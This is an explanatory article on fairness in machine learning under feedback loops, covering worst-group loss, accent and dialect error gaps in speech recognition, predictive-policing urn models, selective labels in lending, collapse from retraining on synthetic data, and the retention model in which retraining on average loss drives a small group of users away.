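# Fairness in machine learning under feedback loops: minimising and certifying the loss of the worst-off group

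## What average accuracy hides about small groups

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Developers usually judge a model by its average performance over everyone in a test set. The average can be high even when the model works badly for some of the people who depend on it, because a group that makes up a twentieth of the test set contributes only a twentieth of the average. Research on fairness in machine learning studies differences in performance between groups of people, which may be defined by race, accent, age, illness or anything else that affects how well a model works.

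The differences matter more when a model affects the data used to train the next one. Suppose a company trains each version of its speech recogniser on recordings from current users. Speakers whom the recogniser often misunderstands may stop using it, and the next version then learns from fewer people like them. This is a feedback loop, because the model's errors change the data that affect the next model's errors. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) formalises both the small-group problem and the loop.

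### Loss, risk and groups

A loss is the penalty for one prediction. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is the error rate. For a model that predicts a number, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The risk R(θ) of a model with parameters θ is its expected loss over the whole population it will serve.

Developers don't have data on the whole population, so they choose the model with the lowest average loss on the data they have. This average-loss training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

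Now divide the population into K groups, where group k makes up a fraction α_k of the whole and the fractions add up to one. Statisticians call such a population a mixture. The group loss R_k(θ) is the expected loss over the members of group k alone. Two summaries of the group losses are then available:

- the risk, R(θ) = α_1 R_1(θ) + … + α_K R_K(θ);
- the worst-group loss, R_max(θ), which is the largest of R_1(θ), …, R_K(θ).

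The risk weights each group's loss by the group's share, while the worst-group loss, R_max, does not depend on shares. If a group with a 1% share sees its loss double from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk rises by only 0.001, which most developers would never notice. If that group was already the worst off, R_max rises by the full 0.1. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for cases where the risk is low but the worst-group loss is high because of a group with a small share. They also assume that the developer knows neither the shares nor who belongs to which group, since an online service often has no demographic records. The developer can then easily estimate the risk but cannot compute R_max directly.

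### A worked example

A simple example shows how training on average loss produces the disparity. It adapts one from the same paper, which used two groups of equal size. Here, 90% of the population are at −1 on a line and 10% are at +1. The model is a single number, θ, used as the prediction for everyone, and each person's loss is the squared distance from θ to their position.

The number with the lowest average squared loss is the mean of the population, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8. A person in the majority is 0.2 away from it and has a loss of 0.04. A person in the minority is 1.8 away and has a loss of 3.24, which is 81 times the majority's. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36.

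The minority does influence this result, and it accounts for nine tenths of the total loss at −0.8. A tiny step to the right, of length d, lowers each minority member's loss by about 3.6d and raises each majority member's loss by about 0.4d. The gain per person is nine times the harm per person, but the majority has nine times as many members, so the two effects cancel and the step does not lower the average loss.

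The min-max choice instead makes the worst-group loss as small as possible. Increasing θ lowers the minority's loss and raises the majority's, so the larger of the two losses is smallest where they are equal, at θ = 0. Each group then has a loss of 1, so the population average is also 1.

| Prediction θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
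| −0.8 (average-loss training) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 0 (min-max) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The min-max choice nearly triples the average loss. Nine people in ten see their own loss rise from 0.04 to 1, while the tenth person's falls from 3.24 to 1. Whether that trade is worth making is a moral question. Someone who wants the smallest total loss will stay at −0.8. Hashimoto and colleagues appeal instead to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. A compromise at −0.5 reduces the minority's loss by almost a third, while the average rises only from 0.36 to 0.45. Going the rest of the way to the min-max choice raises the average to 1.

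Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that when average-loss training has found a model with the lowest possible risk, any model with different group losses must make at least one group worse off. Risk is the sum of the group losses, each weighted by the group's share. A model that made at least one group better off and none worse off would therefore have a risk below the lowest possible, which is a contradiction.

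The result applies only to comparisons between models in a fixed set. In the example, each model in the set predicts a single number for everyone. A model that could tell the groups apart would predict −1 for one and +1 for the other, with no loss for either group. Real systems lie between these extremes. A speech recogniser, for example, receives some evidence of a speaker's accent. The result also concerns the exact minimiser of the true risk. A model fitted to limited data will usually fall short of this minimum, so better data or a better design may help one group without hurting another.

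In this example, the average loss falls as the minority shrinks, even though the minority's own loss rises, which matters for feedback loops. If the minority's share is α, average-loss training gives θ = 2α − 1, a minority loss of 4(1 − α)² and an average loss of 4α(1 − α). When the share falls from 10% to 5%, the minority's loss rises from 3.24 to 3.61, but the average falls from 0.36 to 0.19, so a developer who watched only the average would see a large improvement.

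### Error rates by accent and dialect

Speech recognition offers some of the clearest measurements of accuracy gaps between groups. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number of words the person spoke.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, 2026) tested nine speech recognition models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States. The speakers all read the same set of prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in error. The best model overall, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 4.73%, but the rate was 2.8% for White speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models, and for eight of them the confidence intervals for Black and White speakers did not overlap. The researchers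 could not separate the effects of model design from those of training data, so the gap does not by itself show that Black speakers were underrepresented in the training data.

The same results show that the choice of how to summarise group losses matters. Measured by the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates, the fairest of the nine models was an older one, Wav2Vec2-large, with a ratio of 1.58 against 3.03 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. But Wav2Vec2-large got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. A ratio can be low because the error rate is high for every group. Worst-group loss favours Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which a Black speaker choosing between the two would surely prefer.

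An average can also improve while a group's results get worse. Ginjala and colleagues compared two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a second collection of recordings. The overall word error rate fell from 12.59% with the medium version to 10.96% with the large one. For speakers with Indian accents it rose from 13.2% to 19.0%, largely because the large version inserted words nobody had said, sometimes in repeating loops. These speakers supplied only 511 of roughly 16,400 recordings, about 3%, so their increase of almost six points added only about 0.2 points to the overall rate, and gains for other speakers more than offset it.

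Newer speech recognisers do not consistently show smaller gaps between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings in a range of English accents. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The gap, averaged over the 16 systems, ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent releases. Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents in a set tends to exaggerate the gap, because chance errors partly determine which accent comes last, but this does less to explain why the gap has not closed.

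Developers use standard test sets partly to check that a new speech recogniser is no worse than the old one. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems gave any attention to variety of accent. Even a test set that includes minority accents gives little protection if the developer reports only one average for all of it. Meta did this with a multilingual recogniser. English was a small part of the test set, and minority accents were a small part of the English. In one set of recordings, that recogniser's error rate on the English of Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. Error rates on standard accents also rose between some releases, but by less.

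The worst-off group can also differ from one system to another. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, a 2025 study of four commercial speech recognisers, found mean word error rates of 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. With Google's system, African American speakers fared worst, at 26%. With IBM's, they had the same error rate as Caucasian Americans, 21%, while the rate for ChicanX speakers was 35%. A developer who replaces a model may therefore protect the wrong group by assuming that the group that did worst under the old model will also do worst under the new one.

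The gap is smaller in written language. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when it reasoned step by step, solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the dialect versions. All eight models compared did worse overall on the dialect versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Yang also computed how training on each text would change a model's parameters. The changes from a problem and its dialect version were less similar than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. This is a milder form of the conflict in the worked example, where the two groups pull θ in opposite directions. If it holds during full-scale training, what a model learns from the majority's texts will only partly carry over to the minority's.

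### When the groups themselves are averages

A group's loss is also an average, so it can hide differences within the group. A recent example from hiring shows this for selection rates rather than loss.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants by how they play a set of online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The paper tests for discrimination using the American "four-fifths rule", which flags adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

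Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately, as they argue American guidelines intend. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% showed adverse impact against them, and the affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications.

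Pooling can conceal this because opposite patterns cancel. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account by the research team, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, such a tool might recommend 65% of Black and 55% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 42% and 60% for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers to both kinds of job, the pooled rates are 53.5% and 57.5%, a ratio of 0.93, while the ratio in finance alone is 0.70. In the real data, even grouping jobs by broad occupation concealed almost all of the adverse impact.

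These results do not show how often the models were wrong, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. A low selection rate might therefore reflect many errors or few, and equal selection rates would not prove equal accuracy. But averaging can hide differences in loss just as it hid differences in selection rates, which became visible only when Black applicants were divided by position. Nobody can be sure in advance which division will matter, and the data may lack the labels needed to make it. In this study, more than 60% of the applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis.

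Anyone who retrains a model on data that its own use has affected therefore faces three questions. How does the gap between groups grow from one round to the next? How can developers counter it in training, both when they know the groups and when they do not? What limit on the worst-off group's loss can they guarantee, under which assumptions, and for how long?

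## The ways a decision can bias the data that follow

A model can affect its own future training data in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops into five types by what the decision changes: which people the model assesses, people's real characteristics, the measurements of those characteristics, people's outcomes, or the data for retraining. The table below combines the middle three types, because in each the decision changes something about the person or their record. It splits the last type in two, because a missing outcome and a machine-written example need different remedies.

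| What the decision changes | How the next data become biased | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Who stays in the data | People whom the model serves badly leave | A group's share of users falls after its errors rise |
| Whose outcome anyone observes | Refused people leave no outcome behind | Outcomes are missing for everyone below some score |
| People, or the records about them | The decision alters behaviour, prospects or measurements | Similar people who got different decisions differ later |
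| Where training examples come from | Model output enters the next training set | Examples or labels trace back to an earlier model |

One system can contain all of these loops. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid, and the refusal may discourage similar people from applying. If the lender approves someone but charges a high interest rate because it fears a default, the higher payments may cause that default.

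Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patient population is ageing, which would happen whatever software the hospital used. A system for prioritising patients might also change who arrives. To attribute a change to a feedback loop, a developer therefore needs a comparison, such as people who were not subject to the decision or the same system without retraining.

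### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

A reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance and a balancing loop dampens it. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate the difference with two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, which makes the prediction look correct. The other predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so staff arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

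A balancing loop can still oscillate instead of settling down, as Pagan and colleagues point out. For example, after successful follow-up care, a hospital's records show high-risk patients who did not return. If the hospital retrains its model on those records without noting who received the care, the new model may rate such patients as low-risk. They would then lose the care and start returning to hospital again.

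A loop can even remove initial bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that estimates people's interest in an item from their past clicks. For one of two groups, the initial estimates were too low by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks gave the recommender better evidence, and the underestimate shrank to about zero. In simulations where the recommendations changed people's interests, the two groups moved further apart.

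Finding a biased model in a loop therefore does not show that the loop caused the bias. The data may have been biased from the start, and the loop may have preserved, increased or reduced that bias. A simple model of policing lets us work out which of these happens.

### Predictive policing as an urn

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next suggestions. Patrols go where crime was recorded, and officers record crime where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process with one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in area A and a black ball for each crime on record in area B. Each day has three steps:

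1. Draw a ball at random. The officer patrols A if it is red and B if it is black.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate in that area.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas but that police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B. The officer goes to A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of new records come from A, and its expected share stays at 60% rather than moving towards half. A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, it is typically within about five percentage points of 60%. With one record each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, because early finds change the odds much more than later ones.

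When crime rates are equal, the loop does not, on average, enlarge the initial imbalance. It preserves an imbalance based on many records, but can create one by chance when there are few records.

Unequal crime rates produce a runaway loop. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, an evenly split urn draws 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%, of its new records from B. When B's share of the urn is 60%, B supplies 62.3% of new records. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols with probability 1, whatever the starting counts, although it has only 52.4% of the crime.

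The process can approach this limit very slowly. If each area starts with 100 records and the process follows its average course, B's share is only about 64% after 100,000 records. The process converges faster when the crime rates differ more.

The result also depends on leaving out crimes that residents report, which are recorded wherever the officer is. Suppose residents report crime at the true rates, and their reports count as much as the crimes the officer finds. With rates of 10% and 11%, the model then sends 53.6% of patrols to B, very close to the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the distortion entirely, and it grows with the difference in crime rates. But a police force that relies heavily on accurate reports from residents should not expect the extreme outcome.

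Their correction is to discard some of the officer's finds. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police drop 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates of λ, the chance of adding a record from A on a given day is 0.9 × λ × 0.1, and the chance of adding one from B is 0.1 × λ × 0.9. Both equal 0.09λ, so new records reflect crime rather than patrols. In this example, the police discard 82% of what officers find. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, a standard method in survey statistics.

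Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Most of this bias was already in the data before the simulated loop began. They then ran a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, for a simulated year, 300 times. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the correct ratio, even when the data included many reports from residents. With the correction, the predictions fluctuated around that ratio.

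The correction assumes that officers find the same share of crime in each area. If they recorded twice the share of offences in A as in B, the corrected urn would settle on a ratio of two to one even if both areas had equal crime. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) argues that filters of this kind target loops in arrest data, whereas police need a way to deal with racial bias from any source of data.

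Most of the evidence on policing loops comes from simulations. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, patrols covered neighbourhoods more evenly on the first day than about a year later. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup into PredPol, a program that police have used. The investigation found that PredPol often predicted less crime in mostly white neighbourhoods than in others, by orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence of a disparity, but it cannot separate the effect of a feedback loop from that of biased initial records.

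### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

In the urn model, a place without a patrol produces no records. A lender, by contrast, usually knows a good deal about the people it refuses, including their income and credit history, but not whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model should predict. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), the problem also arises in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

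A lender does not learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and these can be most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American lending platform, which refused 337,277 of them. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. Judging from the repayment records alone, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have. The hiring records in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) have the same gap, because the firm learned how well applicants did only if it interviewed them.

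An important result about retraining assumes that the developer sees everybody's outcome, so missing outcomes undermine it. The result comes from performative prediction, a framework in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it is later used on. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable model, meaning one that is optimal on the distribution its own deployment produces. The main condition is that εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

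*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go without that assumption. In its example, adapted here to lending, every applicant would repay. A feature x equals −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to, say, 5. The lender approves people whose estimated probability is at least 50%. The loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

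If the lender saw every outcome, it would choose θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% probability of repaying and therefore a loan. If it instead starts with any θ above 0, it refuses the 90% of applicants with x = −1 and sees outcomes only for those with x = +1, who repay. Raising θ improves the predictions for them, so retraining moves θ all the way to 5. The model then gives the refused applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, and retraining can't correct this estimate because the lender never sees their outcomes.

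The average loss is now 0.007 on the approved borrowers but 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 over all applicants at θ = 0. The example is contrived, and a slightly more flexible model could predict repayment for everyone. But the applicants never change, so selective labels can ruin retraining even when the population does not respond to the decisions.

The paper's remedy has the lender use what it knows about each refused applicant to state a range that must contain the true probability of repayment. Training uses the actual loss for approved borrowers and, for refused applicants, an upper bound on the expected loss given that range. For a linear model, one round of this training produces a model within (R/γ) × W of the one that training with every outcome would produce. R limits the size of the features, and W is the average width of the ranges over all applicants, counting approved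 ones as zero. In the paper's lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with complete outcomes.

The lending example also shows a limit of the method. A lender with no outside knowledge must use the range from 0% to 100%. The remedy then gives θ ≈ 0.1 instead of 5, and the refused applicants' estimated chance of repaying rises from 0.7% to 47%. That estimate is far better but still below 50%, so the lender goes on refusing them. If the lender knew that at least 20% of them would repay, training would return θ to 0 and they would all get loans. The lender cannot learn this from the approved borrowers' records without assuming something about how the two groups are related. It could instead approve a few people whom it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. *Hiring as Exploration* similarly studies screening CVs partly to learn about applicants.

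### When model output becomes training data

Developers may also train a model on text, images or labels that an earlier model produced. They may do this deliberately, because human data are expensive, or by accident, because data collected from the web include model output. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of models in which each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels and each generator learned from its predecessor's output. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the two processes together cut accuracy by 15% and erased the minority group. Choosing training batches that represented every combination of group and label reduced the harm.

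Chance alone can remove a small group. Suppose each version of a generative model trains only on a finite sample of the previous version's output. Even if each version reproduces the groups' shares correctly on average, the shares drift at random. If a sample contains nobody from the minority, later versions cannot restore it. Because the average share never changes, a group that starts at 10% has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing, though with large samples this takes a very large number of versions.

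Generators that favour typical examples can eliminate a group much faster. Suppose 60% of the people in a set of ambiguous photographs are men. A classifier that labels everyone "man" raises the recorded share of men from 60% to 100% in one generation, while one that assigns the label to a random 60% keeps the share unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) likewise found, in *Data Feedback Loops*, that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

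Whether old data are kept or discarded also affects the outcome. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that variety inevitably disappears if synthetic data replace all the real data in each generation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which keeping the old real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. Keeping the old data makes the process more like the policing urn, where early records never disappear. The minority's share can still end up too low, but it need not reach zero.

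Recent experiments on language models have given conflicting results on how readily bias grows. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations, then for five rounds on biographies the model had written itself, each beginning with the opening words of a human one. The paper measured bias as the average squared difference between how often the model recognised men's and women's occupations. This was 10.3 for the original model, 13.2 after training on the human biographies and 19.4 after the five rounds. Almost a third of the increase came from training on the human biographies, before the loop began.

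In another version, the model saw three human biographies as examples and wrote new ones from scratch. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. Accuracy at choosing between two occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model was getting worse for everyone.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. In the experiments that used model-written documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs to those of the original model. When they restarted from the original model in each round, traits mostly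 persisted or faded.

Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting in each round, and it helped less. The accuracy gap between men and women still reached 17.9, compared with 19.4 under continuous training. Both papers suggest that continuous training is riskier, but Roe and colleagues measured a model's tendency to flatter, so their results are only indirect evidence about group loss.

Experiments with images also give mixed results. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced real photographs in two training sets with generated ones. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) describes bias as multiplied by a factor in each generation, so it grows only when the factor is above 1. The factor depends on the data, the model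 and the quality of the generated images. A loop can also operate without retraining. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports demographic drift when models repeatedly generate images and describe them.

These are all laboratory experiments. They show that such loops can harm a small group, but they don't measure how much synthetic text has affected commercial models.

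### Three simulated years of restaurant recommendations

Most of the studies above look at a single model or a short chain. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates about three years of weekly retraining. It uses GPS records of where people went in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago to simulate 4,000 to 8,000 residents of each metropolitan area. The residents keep their real schedules, but a recommender chooses where they eat, within limits on travel distance and each place's capacity. Every week, the recommender retrains on the previous four months of visits, including those it caused.

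The researchers also ran each recommender without retraining, keeping everything else the same, to isolate the effect of the loop. By the last six months, between 21% and 71% of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the algorithm and the area. Without retraining, the figure was between 5% and 30%. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss of venues in every case. The recommender stops suggesting a venue that has had no recent visits, much as a minority disappears from synthetic data. Venues in quieter and poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to lose all their visits.

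Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation on a scale from 0, for someone who spends equal time around all four income quarters of the population, to 1, for someone who meets only one. The most accurate of the four main algorithms sent people back to the places they already visited most. It left them 15% to 21% more segregated than their real movements did, and retraining caused about three quarters of that increase. In Boston, segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413 for residents of the poorest neighbourhoods, who were already the most segregated.

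Two other algorithms reduced segregation, and retraining reduced it further. But one of them, which recommends places that similar people have visited, also left the most venues empty (62% in Boston), which is bad for small businesses. Ranking less popular venues higher in the recommendations cut the loss of venues in Boston by more than half under every algorithm, and reduced accuracy on past visits by less than 15%.

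The feedback loop was simulated using real movement data. In the main runs, residents followed the recommendations on every food trip, which real people would not do. In additional runs for Boston, residents followed them only 25% to 75% of the time, and the algorithms' ranking on segregation did not change. A venue that "disappeared" had no simulated visitors, which does not mean it would go out of business.

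Field experiments provide a check on such simulations, and the two do not always agree. Weng and colleagues cite simulations in which recommendations made each user's choices more varied but concentrated users as a whole on fewer items. A randomised experiment on the music service Spotify found the reverse, with each user's choices becoming less varied and users as a whole spreading across more items.

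## How retraining on average loss can drive a group away

When people leave because a model serves them badly, the next model is trained without their data. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loop with a short mathematical model, and much of the later work varies their assumptions. Their central result is that retraining on average loss can lead to unfairness even from a perfectly fair start, with two groups of the same size and the same loss.

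### The retention model

In each round, a developer trains a model on data from the current users, the users try it, and some of them leave. The fraction of a group that stays depends only on the group's loss, through a decreasing function ν, the retention function. If group k has n_k users and a loss of R_k, its expected number of users in the next round is

n_k × ν(R_k) + b_k,

where b_k is the number of new users from that group who arrive each round.

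Suppose the loss is the error rate and users leave with a probability equal to it, so that ν(x) = 1 − x. A group with 1,000 users, an error rate of 20% and 100 arrivals each round will have 900 users in the next round. It will keep shrinking towards 500 users, where departures equal arrivals. Under these assumptions, a group's eventual size is its arrivals per round divided by its error rate, b_k/R_k, so doubling the error rate halves that size even if nobody retrains the model.

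Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the sizes of the groups then affect the model. A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stays the same after the developer trains on those users, some leave, and others arrive. A fixed point is fair if every group has the same loss. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Since user numbers always fluctuate a little by chance, a system won't stay at an unstable fixed point for long, even if it is fair.

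### How a small imbalance grows

If one of two otherwise equal groups gains a few extra users, the imbalance carries over to the next round in two ways. First, some of the extra users stay. Second, retraining fits the model more closely to the larger group, which lowers that group's loss, so more of its members stay. The smaller group's loss rises, so fewer of its members stay. New arrivals don't widen the gap, because they add the same number to both groups. The fair state is unstable if the two effects together produce a larger imbalance than the original one.

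For K groups of equal size with the same loss R, the condition for instability is

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| × ρ/K > 1.

The first term is the fraction of the extra users who stay. In the second, ν′(R) is the slope of the retention function, which measures how sensitive users are to loss. The factor ρ measures how strongly the groups' losses respond when the mix of users changes. For a model with one parameter, ρ is the sum of the squared slopes of the group losses, divided by the curvature of the average loss. It is large when the group losses slope steeply in different directions and the average loss has little curvature.

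Hashimoto and colleagues apply the condition to a symmetric version of the earlier example, with one group at −1, an equal group at +1, squared loss and a retention function of e^(−x). The result also follows directly:

1. With equal groups, average-loss training gives θ = 0. Both groups have a loss of 1, and a fraction 1/e of each, about 37%, stays. If b new users join each group per round, the sizes settle at N = b/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58b.
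2. Now add d users to the group at +1 and remove d from the other. The mean, and so the model, moves to θ = d/N.
3. The larger group's loss falls from 1 to (1 − θ)², or about 1 − 2θ. Its retention rises to about (1/e)(1 + 2θ).
4. In the next round it has about (N + d) × (1/e)(1 + 2d/N) + b users. Ignoring the tiny term in d², this is N + 3d/e.

The surplus has grown from d to 3d/e, or about 1.10d. One third of the new surplus is extra users who stayed, and two thirds comes from the group's better retention. While the imbalance is small, it doubles about every seven rounds.

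The general formula gives the same answer. At θ = 0, the slopes of the two losses are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The left side is then 1/e + (1/e) × 4/2 = 3/e. The paper prints the curvature as 1/2, the inverse of the true value, but its value for ρ is correct.

The approximation no longer holds once the imbalance is large, but the model is easy to simulate. The table shows a simulation that starts from a 60–40 split, with 1,000 people joining each group every round.

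| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 1,270 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2,310 | 1,250 | 1.69 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2,980 | 1,160 | 2.07 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 6,260 | 1,060 | 2.92 | 0.50 |

The minority's loss doubles while the average loss almost halves. The number of minority users falls by only a sixth, so a developer who expects many users to leave at once could easily miss the problem. By round 20, however, nearly all the minority users are newcomers, and about 95% of them will leave before the next round. The minority's share of users shrinks mainly because majority users, now well served, stay and their number grows.

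### What makes the fair state unstable

The growth factor of 1.10 is only slightly above 1, and modest changes to the assumptions can move it below 1 or further above it. The same derivation gives the following factors under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth factor of a small imbalance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.10 |
| Users half as sensitive to loss: ν(x) = e^(−x/2) | 1.21 |
| Users twice as sensitive: ν(x) = e^(−2x) | 0.68 |
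| A further tenth of those who would stay leave for unrelated reasons | 0.99 |
| New users have the same mix as current users | 1.74 |

More sensitive users make the fair state stable because fewer of them stay. With a loss of 1, only 14% stay, so most users in any round are newcomers, who are evenly split between the groups. This steady stream of arrivals from both groups is the main limit on the imbalance. If people instead join because friends recommend the service, new users will resemble current ones and will no longer reduce the imbalance. The model's assumption of constant arrivals is therefore optimistic for a group that is already shrinking.

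Absolute loss is worse than squared loss, which moves the model only in proportion to the imbalance between the groups. Under absolute loss, the best single prediction is the median rather than the mean. When the groups are the same size, every θ between −1 and +1 has the same average loss, so training might return 0. If one group has even a single extra member, the median jumps to that group's position, making its loss 0 and the other group's 2. The larger group then keeps a higher fraction of its users, so it is still larger in the next round and the median stays where it is. This happens with any decreasing retention function, so the fair state is unstable however patient users are.

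Retraining on average loss can drive a group away even when one model would serve everyone well. In another example from the same paper, a straight decision boundary classifies two equal-sized clusters accurately, but the best boundary for either cluster alone does no better than a coin toss on the other. Average-loss training starts near the shared boundary, but chance differences in accuracy give one cluster slightly more data. In most simulated runs, the other cluster's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

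In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result for two groups with the same retention equation. They assume that whenever a group's share rises, its retention rises and the other group's falls. If both groups are growing at the start and their initial sizes are proportional to their arrivals, a share that starts to rise or fall keeps doing so.

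*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which both groups stay. It models a recommender that must distinguish users who like popular items from users who like niche items. Each class visits more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one. If the features of the two classes point in sufficiently different directions, the recommender learns to serve both, and both stay whatever their sizes. If the features overlap more, the outcome depends on whether the popular class's share of the population exceeds a threshold. In one simulation with a threshold of 35%, niche users left when the popular class made up half the population but stayed when it made up a quarter.

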